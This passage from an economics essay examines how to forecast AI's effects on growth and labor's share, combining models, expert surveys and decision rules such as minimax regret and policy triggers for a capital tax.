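Someone who distrusts the intervals for this reason can still use them as a benchmark for how much growth has to change before the past no longer accounts for it. The next table uses the upper ends of Müller and Watson's widened 90% intervals to show the income above which a path falls outside the range, compared with income under steady 2% growth.

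| Horizon | Upper end of the interval | Income above a 2% trend |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.7% | 19% |
| 25 years | 3.0% | 28% |
| 50 years | 2.9% | 57% |
| 75 years | 3.2% | 146% |

A forecast that AI will make income 15% higher after 50 years than it would otherwise have been may well be correct, but ordinary variation could easily produce or hide a gain of that size. A theorist who forecasts that income will be three times its trend has to justify the forecast by explaining what will be different from every past half-century, because the growth record can't support it.

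The growth paths from the task models fall on both sides of the line. Where a model gives a gain in output but no dates, the table below spreads the gain over 50 years and adds it to a 2% trend. The intervals start in 2014, but US growth has stayed close to 2% since then, so they should be a fair guide to a period starting now.

| Path | Average growth | Upper end of the interval | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
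| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace, to 2075 | 2.2% | 2.9% | Inside |
| Jones and Tonetti, all machines improve like computers, 2020–2040 | 6.4% | 3.7% (10 years) | Outside |
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | about 2% | 2.9% | Inside |
| Korinek and Suh, AGI, in the long run | 18% | 2.9% | Outside |
| Cognitive work becomes free, σ = 0.3 | 2.3% | 2.9% | Inside |
| Cognitive work becomes free, σ = 0.5 | 2.8% | 2.9% | Barely inside |
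| Cognitive work becomes free, σ = 0.75 | 4.4% | 2.9% | Outside |

The last three rows differ only in σ. With σ at 0.3, growth over the half-century would look ordinary even if AI did all cognitive work at no cost.

Over shorter periods, some forecasts are close to the limit. In Marginal Revolution's optimistic scenario, total output grows by 4.1% a year for a decade. Output per person would then grow slightly faster than the ten-year limit of 3.7% if population stayed constant, and slightly slower if population grew by 0.5% a year. Aghion and Bunel's additional 0.7 percentage points a year would bring growth to about 2.7%, well below the limit, so ten years of growth data would do little to distinguish their estimate from Acemoglu's, which is close to zero.

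The interval covers only average growth, so a path inside it can still end in a transformed economy. Growth of 2% for 40 years and 6% for the next ten averages 2.8% over the 50 years. At the historical pace, even Jones and Tonetti's model run that ends in explosive growth stays inside the interval for 50 years.

Full automation before about 2069 would take average growth for 2026 to 2076 out of the interval, while full automation in the 2070s could leave it inside. This assumes growth follows the earlier calculation for an economy where machines do everything and improve at the pace seen in private business, starting at 7% and reaching 11% ten years later. Ignoring population growth, about seven years of such growth are enough to raise a 50-year average from 2% to 2.9%.

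The same logic gives a rough interval for labor's share of income, which the intervals above don't cover. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share changed by −2, 0 and +9 percentage points over three periods of about 25 years. If such changes are independent and have no underlying trend, the 90% interval for the change over the next 50 years is about ±18 points. Labor's share was 58% in 2023, so the interval for its level is 40% to 76%.

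This interval is based on only three observations, so it is only a rough guide to what would be unusual. The forecast share of 59% after 50 years at Jones and Tonetti's historical rates falls inside it. If automation speeds up to the computer sector's pace while machines keep improving at their old pace, the share falls from 60% to 38%, which is just outside the interval. A share of 10% or less by 2075, which Restrepo's cap would allow on several of the compute paths, is far outside it.

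## Combining models, data and expert judgment

The earlier steps produce forecasts that cannot all come true. Korinek and Suh's economy grows by 2% a year in one run and eventually by 18% in another, and labor's share of income in 2075 could be near 60% or near zero. A forecaster who picks one of these ignores the chance that it is wrong, while averaging them gives a number that no model supports. A mixture keeps all the forecasts and gives each a probability:

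1. List the regimes, meaning the different ways the economy could turn out to work. Exactly one must come true, so each needs a test and a date, such as "by 2040 machines can do all paid work as cheaply as people".
2. Give each regime a probability. The probabilities must sum to 100%.
3. For each regime, make a conditional forecast, with a spread, as if that regime were certain.
4. Add up. For example, the chance that growth exceeds 5% is the chance of each regime times the chance of such growth within it, summed over all regimes.

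Published scenarios are a good source of candidates for the list. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out five for world output. They include Acemoglu's estimate of a modest boost, a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could raise annual output by 7% over ten years, growth of 18% a year after full automation, and growth of 30% or more by the end of this decade. These scenarios overlap. The first two could both describe the 2020s in an economy that reaches 18% growth in the 2050s, so a forecaster has to specify when each scenario applies before assigning probabilities.

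### A survey that follows these steps

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked for both the probabilities and the conditional forecasts. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of very accurate forecasts, mostly from a US government tournament) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete. About 3% of the experts they contacted finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues partly correct for this by reweighting.

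Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

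The scenarios describe capabilities, not adoption, so a respondent could expect capabilities to advance rapidly and still think firms would be slow to use them. The table gives the economists' average probabilities and median forecasts. Labor force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
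| Probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | |
| GDP growth per year, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Labor force participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Labor's share of income, 2050 | 52% | 50% | 45% | 50% |

The other groups give the rapid scenario similar probabilities: 16.1% for AI experts, 12.6% for superforecasters and 18.1% for the public. They differ more about its economic effects. If progress is rapid, the median AI expert expects growth of 5.3% around 2050 and a labor share of 40%. The paper's abstract gives growth of "around 4%" in this scenario because it combines the economists with the AI experts.

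No median forecast comes close to the limit results. In the rapid scenario, the economists' 80% interval for growth around 2050 runs from 1.0% to 7.0%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the same survey, lists the reasons economists gave for expecting modest effects: electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, power plants and data centers take years to build, and an aging population and trade wars may offset some of the gain.

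Karger and colleagues attribute the loss of about 10 million jobs in the rapid scenario to AI, "roughly half" of the fall in participation. Their calculation gives 60%, or 11 million, but it assumes that AI has no effect in the slow scenario. They round down because that assumption is only approximately true.

The Congressional Budget Office projects labor force participation of about 62% in 2050, and the economists' unconditional forecast is nearly four points lower. Most of that gap has little to do with how fast AI improves, since even in the slow scenario the economists expect a rate three points below the official one.

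### Why medians need not add up

We can rebuild the economists' unconditional forecast for participation by weighting the three conditional ones:

0.386 × 59.2% + 0.474 × 57.0% + 0.140 × 55.0% = 57.6%

They actually gave 58.3%. The next table repeats the calculation for growth and for two of the other groups.

| | Growth, rebuilt | Growth, as given | Participation, rebuilt | Participation, as given |
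|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.6% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 58.3% |
| AI experts | 3.7% | 3.0% | 58.5% | 59.7% |
| Superforecasters | 2.6% | 2.5% | 58.1% | 58.2% |

Such gaps don't prove that anyone made a mistake, because the forecasts are medians. A single forecaster might see an 86% chance that participation will be 59% and a 14% chance that it will be 45%. Her median is 59%, because that outcome has more than half of the probability, but her mean, the probability-weighted average, is 57%.

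Taking the median across people adds a second gap. Suppose three forecasters each give rapid progress a 10% chance and report means.

| | Participation without rapid progress | With rapid progress | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 60% | 58% | 59.8% |
| Second forecaster | 59% | 40% | 57.1% |
| Third forecaster | 55% | 55% | 55.0% |
| Median | 59% | 55% | 57.1% |
| Mean | 58% | 51% | 57.3% |

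Each forecaster's row is consistent, and so is the row of means, since 90% of 58 plus 10% of 51 is 57.3. Weighting the medians the same way gives 58.6% instead of 57.1%, because the median in each column can come from a different person. If the forecasters also disagreed about the chance of rapid progress, the means would add up only if each person's conditional forecast were weighted by their own probability for that scenario.

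Some respondents were inconsistent. A forecaster who thinks rapid progress is likely and its effects are very uncertain cannot consistently give a narrow unconditional range. Karger and colleagues dropped such answers from their analysis of disagreement. They give the proportion for economists as 11% to 21% in their text, but as 6% to 16% in their detailed results.

A forecaster building a mixture should use full distributions, or at least means, and treat the published medians as approximations. The approximation is good to within a percentage point for economists but poor for AI experts' growth forecasts, because a minority of those experts expects very fast growth.

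### Disagreement about progress and about effects

People might disagree about the future economy because they expect different progress in AI, or because they expect different effects from the same progress. Cunningham (2025) argued that most of the disagreement is of the first kind. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the economists' combined forecasts into four parts.

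| Source of variance | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty about the scenario | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the chance of each scenario | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Nearly all disagreement between economists is about the effects of AI. Each economist's own uncertainty is larger than the disagreement between them, and most of it would remain even if they knew how AI would progress.

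The method could have found that disagreement about progress matters more than disagreement about its effects. In an invented example from Karger and colleagues, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the other 10%, and both expect it to bring growth of 6% or 8% instead of about 2%. Disagreement about progress then accounts for 11% of the variance and disagreement about effects for 3%. In the real survey, the median economist expects rapid progress to add only 0.7 percentage points to growth compared with moderate progress, so even large differences over its probability hardly change the growth forecasts.

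The split has a small flaw. It treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario, so it counts disagreement over which of the two is coming as disagreement about effects. A rough correction, using the spread in economists' probabilities for the slow scenario, moves one to two percentage points of the 19.4% for growth, which does not change the conclusion.

When Karger and colleagues combine the forecasts, they cap growth at 10% a year so that a few outliers don't dominate the variance. But a quarter of the AI experts see at least a one in ten chance of growth of about 16% or more around 2050 if progress is rapid. The cap makes sense for measuring typical disagreement, but it removes the outcomes that matter most for average income.

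### A small chance of very fast growth

Suppose there is a 90% chance that income grows by 2% a year for 50 years and a 10% chance that it grows by 10%. With continuous compounding, income ends up at 2.7 times today's level in the first case and 148 times in the second. The median is 2.7. The mean is

0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 148 = 17

Mean income across the two regimes is 17 times its starting level. An economy would have to grow by 5.7% a year to reach that level, but neither regime has growth near that rate. (If growth compounds once a year, the mean is 14 times the starting level, which corresponds to 5.4%.) The fast regime has a probability of only 10% but accounts for 86% of the mean, and its share rises with the horizon.

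| Horizon | Median income factor | Mean income factor | Growth rate that gives the mean | Part of the mean from fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.2% | 20% |
| 25 years | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.0% | 45% |
| 50 years | 2.7 | 17 | 5.7% | 86% |
| 100 years | 7.4 | 2,209 | 7.7% | over 99% |

Over 50 years the mean therefore depends mostly on two guesses, the chance of fast growth and the rate of that growth. If the chance is 5% instead of 10%, the mean falls from 17 to 10. If the chance stays at 10% but the fast growth rate is 8% a year instead of 10%, the mean falls from 17 to 8. The median is 2.7 in all these cases.

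The right summary depends on the use. The median is right for someone who wants a level that income is equally likely to be above or below. The mean is right for quantities proportional to the outcome, such as expected tax revenue at a fixed rate. For a question about a threshold, such as whether a pension fund will run out of money, the forecaster needs the probability of crossing it, which neither the median nor the mean gives.

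The usual justification for using the mean also doesn't apply here. An insurer can rely on the average loss because it covers thousands of separate houses. A country gets only one of the two growth regimes, and in this example its income can't end up near 17 times today's.

Labor's share of income needs even more care. Suppose it is 58% in the slow regime and 5% in the fast one. The expected share is then 53%, but expected labor income is only 12% of expected total income, because most of the expected income comes from the fast regime, where labor's share is low. Both numbers are correct, but a treasury needs the 12% to compare expected revenue from a tax on wages with expected revenue from a tax on all income.

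### Weitzman's argument about discount rates

Economists face the same arithmetic when they calculate the present value of events centuries away. At a discount rate r, a dollar in t years is worth e^(−rt) dollars today, and e^(−rt) is called the discount factor. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) argues that when the future rate is unknown, one should average the possible discount factors rather than the rates.

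If a rate has a 90% chance of being 2% and a 10% chance of being 10%, its average is 2.8%. Averaging the discount factors over 50 years gives the same present value as a single rate of 2.2%, whereas averaging growth factors with the same two rates gave 5.7%. The high rate dominates the average growth factor because it produces a very large one, but it contributes almost nothing to the average discount factor, which therefore depends mostly on the low rate.

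Weitzman proves that the effective discount rate converges to the lowest possible rate as the time horizon grows. He weights each scenario by its probability times its discount factor, so the weight of any scenario with a higher rate shrinks towards zero relative to the weight of the scenario with the lowest rate.

Weitzman's conclusion is itself a limit result, so we should ask how quickly the weights approach the limit. If discount rates of 2% and 10% are equally likely, the lower one has 90% of the weight after 27 years. If the rates are 2% and 3%, that takes 220 years. For a 50-year project, the conclusion is therefore useful only when the possible rates are far apart.

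Gollier (2009), in *Should we Discount the Far-Distant Future at its Lowest Possible Rate?*, disputes the averaging itself, calling it arbitrary to assume that society should accept every project with a positive expected present value. Averaging an investment's future value, instead of a future payment's present value, seems just as reasonable but favors the highest rate. Gollier and Weitzman (2009) show that the two methods agree once people plan their consumption optimally and the probabilities are adjusted for risk. They conclude that the appropriate rate still declines towards its lowest possible value.

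The adjustment matters for growth forecasts too. *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman, 2009) weights each future by how much an additional dollar would be worth to people living in it. A dollar is worth less to people 148 times richer than to people 2.7 times richer, so a mean income factor of 17 greatly overstates how much better off society should expect to be. But the adjustment has to use the incomes of the people concerned. In the example with a labor share of 5%, wage income in the fast regime rises only 13-fold.

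### Putting a limit result into the mixture

A limit theorem can supply the conditional forecast for one regime in a mixture. For example, suppose that in the economists' forecasts for 2050, labor's share has a standard deviation of 5 points within each scenario, about what Jones and Tonetti's three historical changes over 25 years suggest. We can then split the 14% probability of rapid progress between two cases. In the first, with a probability of 10%, people remain essential and labor's share is 45%, as the median economist expects. In the second, with a probability of 4%, machines can do all essential work well before 2050 and labor's share has fallen to 10%. Restrepo's cap allows a share that low by 2049 if compute keeps growing 1,000-fold every 16 years and the low estimate of the brain's computing power is right.

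| | Economists' scenarios only | With 4% on full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Median labor share, 2050 | 50% | 50% |
| Mean labor share | 50.1% | 48.7% |
| Chance of a share below 40% | 3.6% | 7.0% |
| Chance of a share below 20% | practically zero | 3.9% |
| Lower end of the 90% interval | 41% | 37% |

The new regime leaves the median unchanged but doubles the chance of a share below 40%. The 4% is only an illustration. It implies that, if AI progress is rapid until 2030, full automation has a little under a 30% chance of following soon enough. People who disagree about the result can say whether they dispute the 14%, the 30% or the share of 10%.

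If the probability of full automation is 6% instead of 4%, with the rest of the 14% unchanged in character, the lower end of the 90% interval drops from 37% to 15%. This happens because the interval leaves out the lowest 5% of outcomes, which is enough to exclude all of a regime with a probability of 4% but not all of one with 6%. When regimes are this far apart, reporting each regime's probability and forecast is better than reporting a single interval.

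### Choosing the weights

A forecaster can set the probabilities by how well each model fits the data. She starts with some weights, multiplies each by the probability of the observed data under that model, and rescales them to sum to 100%. This works only if the models made different predictions, so growth data can't yet change the weights on Jones and Tonetti's three assumptions about the last tasks.

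Models that predict different growth rates can still be hard to tell apart. If one predicts 2.0% a year and another predicts 2.2%, and annual growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the data accumulate slowly. Even if the second model is right, fifty years of data typically raise its weight only from 50% to 56%. A jump to 5% growth would show within a few years. Comparing models by how well they fit the data is therefore a good way to reject a claim that fast growth has already begun, but it does little to settle which theory is right about growth after 2050.

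A calibrated model's fit to past data is weaker evidence for its forecasts than it looks, because calibration means choosing parameters that reproduce those data. Adding parameters can improve the fit without improving the forecasts.

Equal weights avoid this problem and are a sensible starting point for models that a forecaster has no reason to rank. But the resulting probabilities depend on how the forecaster divides the list. With one regime for "ordinary growth" and one for "full automation", each gets 50%. If the forecaster splits ordinary growth into slow and moderate AI progress, full automation drops to a third, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about it.

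The remaining source is judgment, usually that of experts, whose record on AI progress gives reasons for caution. In large surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that can outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between two surveys held a year apart. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the date for the full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116 over the same year. Because an estimate like this can move by 48 years in one year, forecasters should put a wide range around it.

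Expert forecasts of AI progress itself have tended to be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped to run the economists' survey, concluded in separate work in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. Experts may already be raising their forecasts. When the institute put the same three scenarios to another panel in February and March 2026, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20% probability, compared with 10% in the main survey. Part of the difference may come from who was on each panel.

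It seems reasonable, then, to give rapid progress a probability above 14%. If we double it to 28% and reduce the probabilities of the other two scenarios proportionally, the economists' expected growth around 2050 rises from 2.6% to 2.7% and expected participation falls from 57.6% to 57.1%. The changes are small because the economists expect rapid progress to have little effect on growth or participation.

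Changing the conditional forecast matters much more. If rapid progress brought growth of 10% instead of 3.5%, expected growth would rise from 2.6% to 3.5% with the probability still at 14%. Experts' record on benchmarks is little help in deciding whether to make that change, because they can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still be right, or even too optimistic, about how quickly firms will use it. No one has a record of forecasting the economic effects of machines that surpass people at most tasks, because none have existed. Karger and colleagues also suspect that their respondents stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently beside each question.

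Judgment works best on narrow questions, not broad ones like the probability of "capital dominance". A forecaster can ask when robots can do construction work as cheaply as people, whether compute will keep doubling every two years, and whether people will pay a large premium for human services. Each answer bears on a premise of a theorem, and others can check it earlier than they can check the limit.

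### Common errors

**Averaging growth rates across regimes.** In the example with growth of 2% or 10%, the average rate is 2.8%, which makes income 4.1 times today's after 50 years, whereas the median is 2.7 times and the mean is 17 times. The forecaster should compute income in each regime before averaging. Averaging rates is correct for successive years on a single path, and for measuring welfare if every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. In the welfare case, the 4.1 is not a forecast of income.

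A forecaster who gives equal weight to each of Jones and Tonetti's three runs at the historical pace and to Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI run puts 75% on Jones and Tonetti's model without having decided to trust it more. It is safer to divide the probability among regimes first, and then among the models within each regime. Overlap between kinds of evidence is harder to see. A statistical forecast, a model calibrated to US history and a survey of economists all draw on the same century of 2% growth, so giving each a third of the weight leaves almost no probability for a break with the past.

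If a report shows a central case with a labor share of 55% in 2075 beside a "full automation" case with a share near zero, but gives no probabilities, some readers will dismiss the second case and others will give it even odds. The author should give the chance that the theorem's premises hold by some date, and the chance that, if they do, the economy gets close to the limit by the forecast date. For instance, if there is a 20% chance that machines can do all essential work by 2060, and a 50% chance that labor's share then falls below 10% by 2075, the theorem contributes 10 percentage points to the probability of a share that low. If people can't roughly agree on those two numbers, they need a decision method that doesn't depend on them.

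## Acting when the date is unknown

People face deep uncertainty when they cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities. They may still agree on what to do, because few decisions require a complete forecast. A finance ministry considering a new tax law, for example, may only need to know whether full automation could plausibly arrive within a few decades.

A recent proposal to tax capital mixes claims that need a date with claims that don't. In December 2025 Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*, in which they argue that full automation would eventually give nearly all income to the owners of capital. They say that a global, highly progressive tax on capital, or on the income from it, would then be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They make no claim about when automation will arrive. Their argument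 has five steps:

1. Today capital and labor are complements. If rich people save more, the additional machines have too few workers to run them, so the return on capital falls and wages rise.
2. Under full automation, machines can make every good or a close substitute for it. More machines no longer need more workers, the return on capital holds up, and capital's share of income goes to one.
3. Wealth is much less equal than income. The Gini coefficient, which is zero if everyone has the same amount and one if a single person has everything, is 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth.
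4. Rich people save more and have access to better investments, so their lead keeps growing.
5. Governments have to redistribute capital, and they have to do it together, because investors can move to countries with lower taxes.

If the premises hold, capital's share of income goes to one and the wealthiest savers end up owning nearly everything, whatever the date. How soon ownership becomes extreme depends on how much faster their wealth grows than everyone else's. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the public stock that households hold. If their holdings grow one percentage point a year faster than other households' holdings, their share takes about 200 years to reach 90%. If the difference is ten points, it takes about 20 years.

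The need for international coordination also depends on how fast capital grows. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. Trammell and Patel estimate that the low-tax country would have twice as much capital after around a decade if the interest rate is 5%, and within a year if it is 100%.

Other disputes about the essay are not about timing. Tom Holden objected that inequality in consumption is what matters, and that a government can reduce it by taxing consumption. Trammell agreed that this could equalize income after tax, but replied that a flat consumption tax would still let ownership of capital become completely concentrated. The choice of tax therefore depends partly on whether the aim is to equalize living standards or power. Zvi's *Dos Capital* lists premises that the essay leaves unstated,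 including that people rather than AI systems own the capital, that property rights survive, and that a government can still collect taxes.

### Does capital's share have to reach 100%?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but points out that the share might stop at 70%. It reaches 100% only if machines become perfect substitutes for workers or if capital grows without bound. For capital to grow without bound, new investment must always earn more than depreciation plus the return that savers require for waiting.

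Rapid progress raises the return that capital must earn, because it makes existing machines obsolete. If machines lose 30% of their value each year and savers require a 3% return, capital has to earn more than 33% before depreciation, regardless of how much capital already exists. The 43% return derived earlier from Jones and Tonetti's data for an economy run by machines would be high enough, but the 17% that capital earns today would not.

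Obsolescence is a weaker obstacle than it appears from these numbers, because the progress that makes old machines obsolete also makes new ones cheaper. Suppose a $1 machine earns 10 cents a year, and its price falls by 25% a year. After five years, a dollar buys 4.2 such machines, which together earn 42 cents a year. Obsolescence can delay capital accumulation but can't stop it as long as additional machines still produce something people value. A shortage of land, which Albrecht also mentions, could stop it.

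People might also keep paying for human work because a human does it. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows that even a mild preference of this kind can reverse the limit. In his example, a person's well-being is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Human services can add at most 1 to well-being, and machine-made goods can add up to 10. If L stays at 1, labor receives 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10. Machine-made goods become so plentiful that an additional one is worth almost nothing.

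Trammell still expects labor's share to fall towards zero, because inventors keep creating new goods for machines to make. As Americans drank more soda, Coca-Cola Original's share of soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today, because companies introduced new sodas. Human services also take up time that people could spend on better machine-made entertainment. These arguments make his forecast plausible, but they rest on analogy and don't prove a limit. He adds that a labor share stuck below 5% would have much the same consequences as zero, so a case for the tax doesn't depend on the exact limit. That case would be weaker if labor's share settled at 30%.

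### Who pays a tax on capital?

Albrecht also argues that the tax would hurt workers. Savers who require a certain after-tax return will invest less until the pre-tax return rises enough to provide it. Workers then have less capital to work with, and their wages fall. Even if countries coordinate the tax so that investors can't move their capital abroad, investors can still save less.

Zvi objects that governments can redistribute the revenue. The table shows the long-run effects of taxing the return on capital after depreciation and giving all the revenue to workers. In this example, capital receives 40% of income, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is one, 5% of capital wears out each year, and savers require a 4% return after tax.

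| Tax rate | Change in wages | Change in workers' income including the revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −6.8% | −0.6% |
| 50% | −22% | −5.7% |

In this example, Albrecht is right about the long run, since the revenue never quite makes up for the lost wages. But the existing machines don't disappear when the tax begins, so workers receive revenue for some years before most of the fall in wages occurs. The tax also takes income from capital owners, so it can reduce inequality even while it leaves workers slightly poorer.

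After full automation, a tax on capital no longer lowers wages in the simplest case of Restrepo's limit, because wages there don't depend on how much computing power exists. The tax slows growth instead, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge. In the earlier example of an economy where machines do everything, cutting investment from 20% to 15% of output lowers capital growth from 3.6% to 1.5% a year. A government that uses the limit to justify the tax therefore still has to judge whether the economy is close enough to it.

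### Slowing automation instead

Governments could also try to slow automation. The Nobel laureate Simon Johnson called a tax on computing power "a sensible policy lever to consider" for this purpose, as quoted by the Cato Institute (2026), which opposes such taxes.

Bond and Kremens find that taxing capital income and redistributing it does better than slowing automation. By their formulas, in the earlier example with flexible hours, lowering the automation rate θ from 3% to 2% a year raises labor's long-run share of income from 20% to 25% but lowers long-run growth from 6% to 4%. If output starts at the same level in both cases, then after about 11 years labor income is lower with the slowdown than without it.

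This comparison concerns the long run, and slowing automation may still help during the transition. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) models displaced workers who need time to move to other work and can't borrow enough to support themselves in the meantime. Firms don't fully account for this delay, so they automate too much. In the model, the government should tax automation while workers are moving, even if it doesn't want to redistribute income. This result assumes that the government can't fully make up for the lack of credit by other means, so good income support for displaced workers would weaken the case for slowing automation.

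### How precise a date does a decision need?

Suppose a measure costs 1 today and prevents a loss of 10 when full automation arrives. At a discount rate of 4% a year, the measure is worth its cost if automation arrives within 58 years. At 2%, the limit is 115 years. The government can therefore decide without knowing the date, as long as it knows whether automation is likely to arrive before the break-even year.

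But a measure that passes this test may still be premature. If the government can adopt it later at the same cost, waiting until shortly before automation arrives is cheaper. Acting now makes sense if delay would make the measure more expensive or impossible, for example because a few owners of capital could become powerful enough to block the tax.

Some decisions can be based on the limit alone. Collecting better data on automation is cheap and useful whatever the date. A law can also specify a condition instead of a date, such as raising the tax on capital only after labor's share of income has stayed below 40% for three years.

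### Minimizing the largest regret

When people can't agree on probabilities, one approach is minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest. An option's regret in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the best option in that future.

The numbers in the next table are invented. "Near" means the economy gets close to the limit before a government that has waited can respond.

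| | Cost if far | Cost if near | Regret if far | Regret if near | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Prepare and watch | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Under minimax regret, the government acts now. If it instead minimizes expected cost, its choice depends on p, the probability of "near". The expected cost is 1 for acting, 10p for waiting, and 0.2 + 3p for preparing, so preparing is cheapest if p is between about 3% and 27%. Below that range the government should wait, and above it the government should act.

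A government that uses minimax regret here therefore makes the same choice as one that thinks the chance of "near" is above 27%. For someone who thinks the chance is 10%, acting costs 1, while preparing has an expected cost of only 0.5.

If the government can divide its effort, it can reduce the largest regret further. If it puts two thirds into acting and one third into preparing, and all costs scale in proportion, its regret is 0.73 in both futures.

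Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody should choose can also change the decision. Suppose the government could abolish existing support for displaced workers, which would save 3 if the limit is far and cost 20 if it is near. The largest regret from doing so is 19, so the government rejects it. But the possible saving of 3 raises the regret of acting now to 4 if the limit is far. The largest regret from preparing rises only to 3.2, so the government switches from acting now to preparing.

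### Bounds instead of point forecasts

The economist Charles Manski recommends reporting the whole range of outcomes that the evidence and credible assumptions allow. Stronger assumptions narrow the range, but fewer people will believe them.

For example, suppose people agree that there is a 20% chance of full automation by 2075 and that labor's share will average 59% without it, but disagree about whether the share under full automation would be zero, 100%, or anything in between. The expected share is then at least 0.8 × 59% = 47% and at most 47% + 20% = 67%. If they also agree that full automation would not raise labor's share, the upper bound falls to 59%. Someone who takes Trammell's example of human services seriously would not accept that assumption.

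We can also put bounds on a probability. If everyone in the invented example agrees that the chance of "near" is between 5% and 25%, they should all prefer preparing, since its expected cost is lowest throughout that range. If the upper bound is 40%, the group has to discuss whether the chance is above or below 27%, but it doesn't have to agree on an exact number.

### Looking for futures in which a plan fails

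*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes robust decision making, in which analysts test a proposed policy against many possible futures to find the conditions under which it fails. They then change the policy to cope with those conditions and test it again. The aim is a policy that does reasonably well across those futures, even if it isn't the best one under any single forecast.

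To apply the idea to the capital tax, suppose a government decides to introduce the tax when labor's share reaches 50%, and counts the plan as a failure if the share is below 30% when the tax takes effect. The next table gives labor's share at that time for different delays. The last two rows assume machines can already do all essential work, so Restrepo's cap holds and labor's share equals the cap.

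| Path of labor's share | 2-year delay | 5-year delay | 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1% a year | 49% | 48% | 45% |
| Falls by 6% a year | 44% | 37% | 27% |
| Follows the cap, compute doubles every two years | 33% | 15% | 3% |
| Follows the cap, compute triples every year | 10% | 0.4% | practically zero |

If labor's share falls at a steady rate, the plan fails when that rate times the delay exceeds about 0.51. With a five-year delay, the plan works if the share falls by up to 10% a year. Passing the law in advance and cutting the delay to two years would also make the plan work if compute doubles every two years and the share follows the cap. If compute triples every year, even two years is too long, and the government has to respond to a sign that appears before labor's share falls.

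A real analysis would vary many more things, such as how much investors respond to the tax and whether other countries join. It would not need to vary the date of full automation in this example, because the plan starts from labor's share and fails only if the share falls too fast afterwards.

### Plans with triggers

The tax plan above has a trigger, a measured level at which the government changes policy. Tax policy may need several such changes. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, argue that the main burden of taxation will have to shift away from labor, and that taxing the resources AI systems accumulate may become desirable later. They separate a first stage, in which labor matters less but people still consume most resources, from a second, in which AI systems produce most economic value and absorb a growing share of resources. A government that wants to follow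 this sequence needs a measurable sign that the second stage has begun.

A trigger is only useful if it gives enough warning. In the invented table, preparing costs 3.2 if the limit is near. That figure could consist of 0.2 for preparing and watching, plus either 1 for acting if the warning comes in time or 10 in losses if it doesn't. The average is 3.2 if the warning has a 78% chance of coming in time. If the chance is above 91%, the average falls below 2, and minimax regret favors preparing over acting now. Better measurement can therefore change the decision by making a timely warning more likely, even if it doesn't improve the estimate of the date.

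False alarms make preparing less attractive. If the indicator has a 20% chance of triggering action when the limit is far, the expected loss from preparing in that case rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The range of probabilities for which preparing has the lowest expected loss then shrinks from 3–27% to about 6–21%.

A trigger based on unemployment, an obvious choice, can miss slow changes. On Patel's podcast in June 2026, Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, discussed telephone operators, whom machines replaced between about 1920 and 1940. The operators found other jobs, mostly at lower pay. An unemployment trigger might never have fired, but one based on displaced workers' earnings might have. Imas also noted that governments responded quickly to the sudden job losses of the COVID-19 pandemic. Formal triggers may therefore be more necessary for slow job losses than for sudden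 ones.

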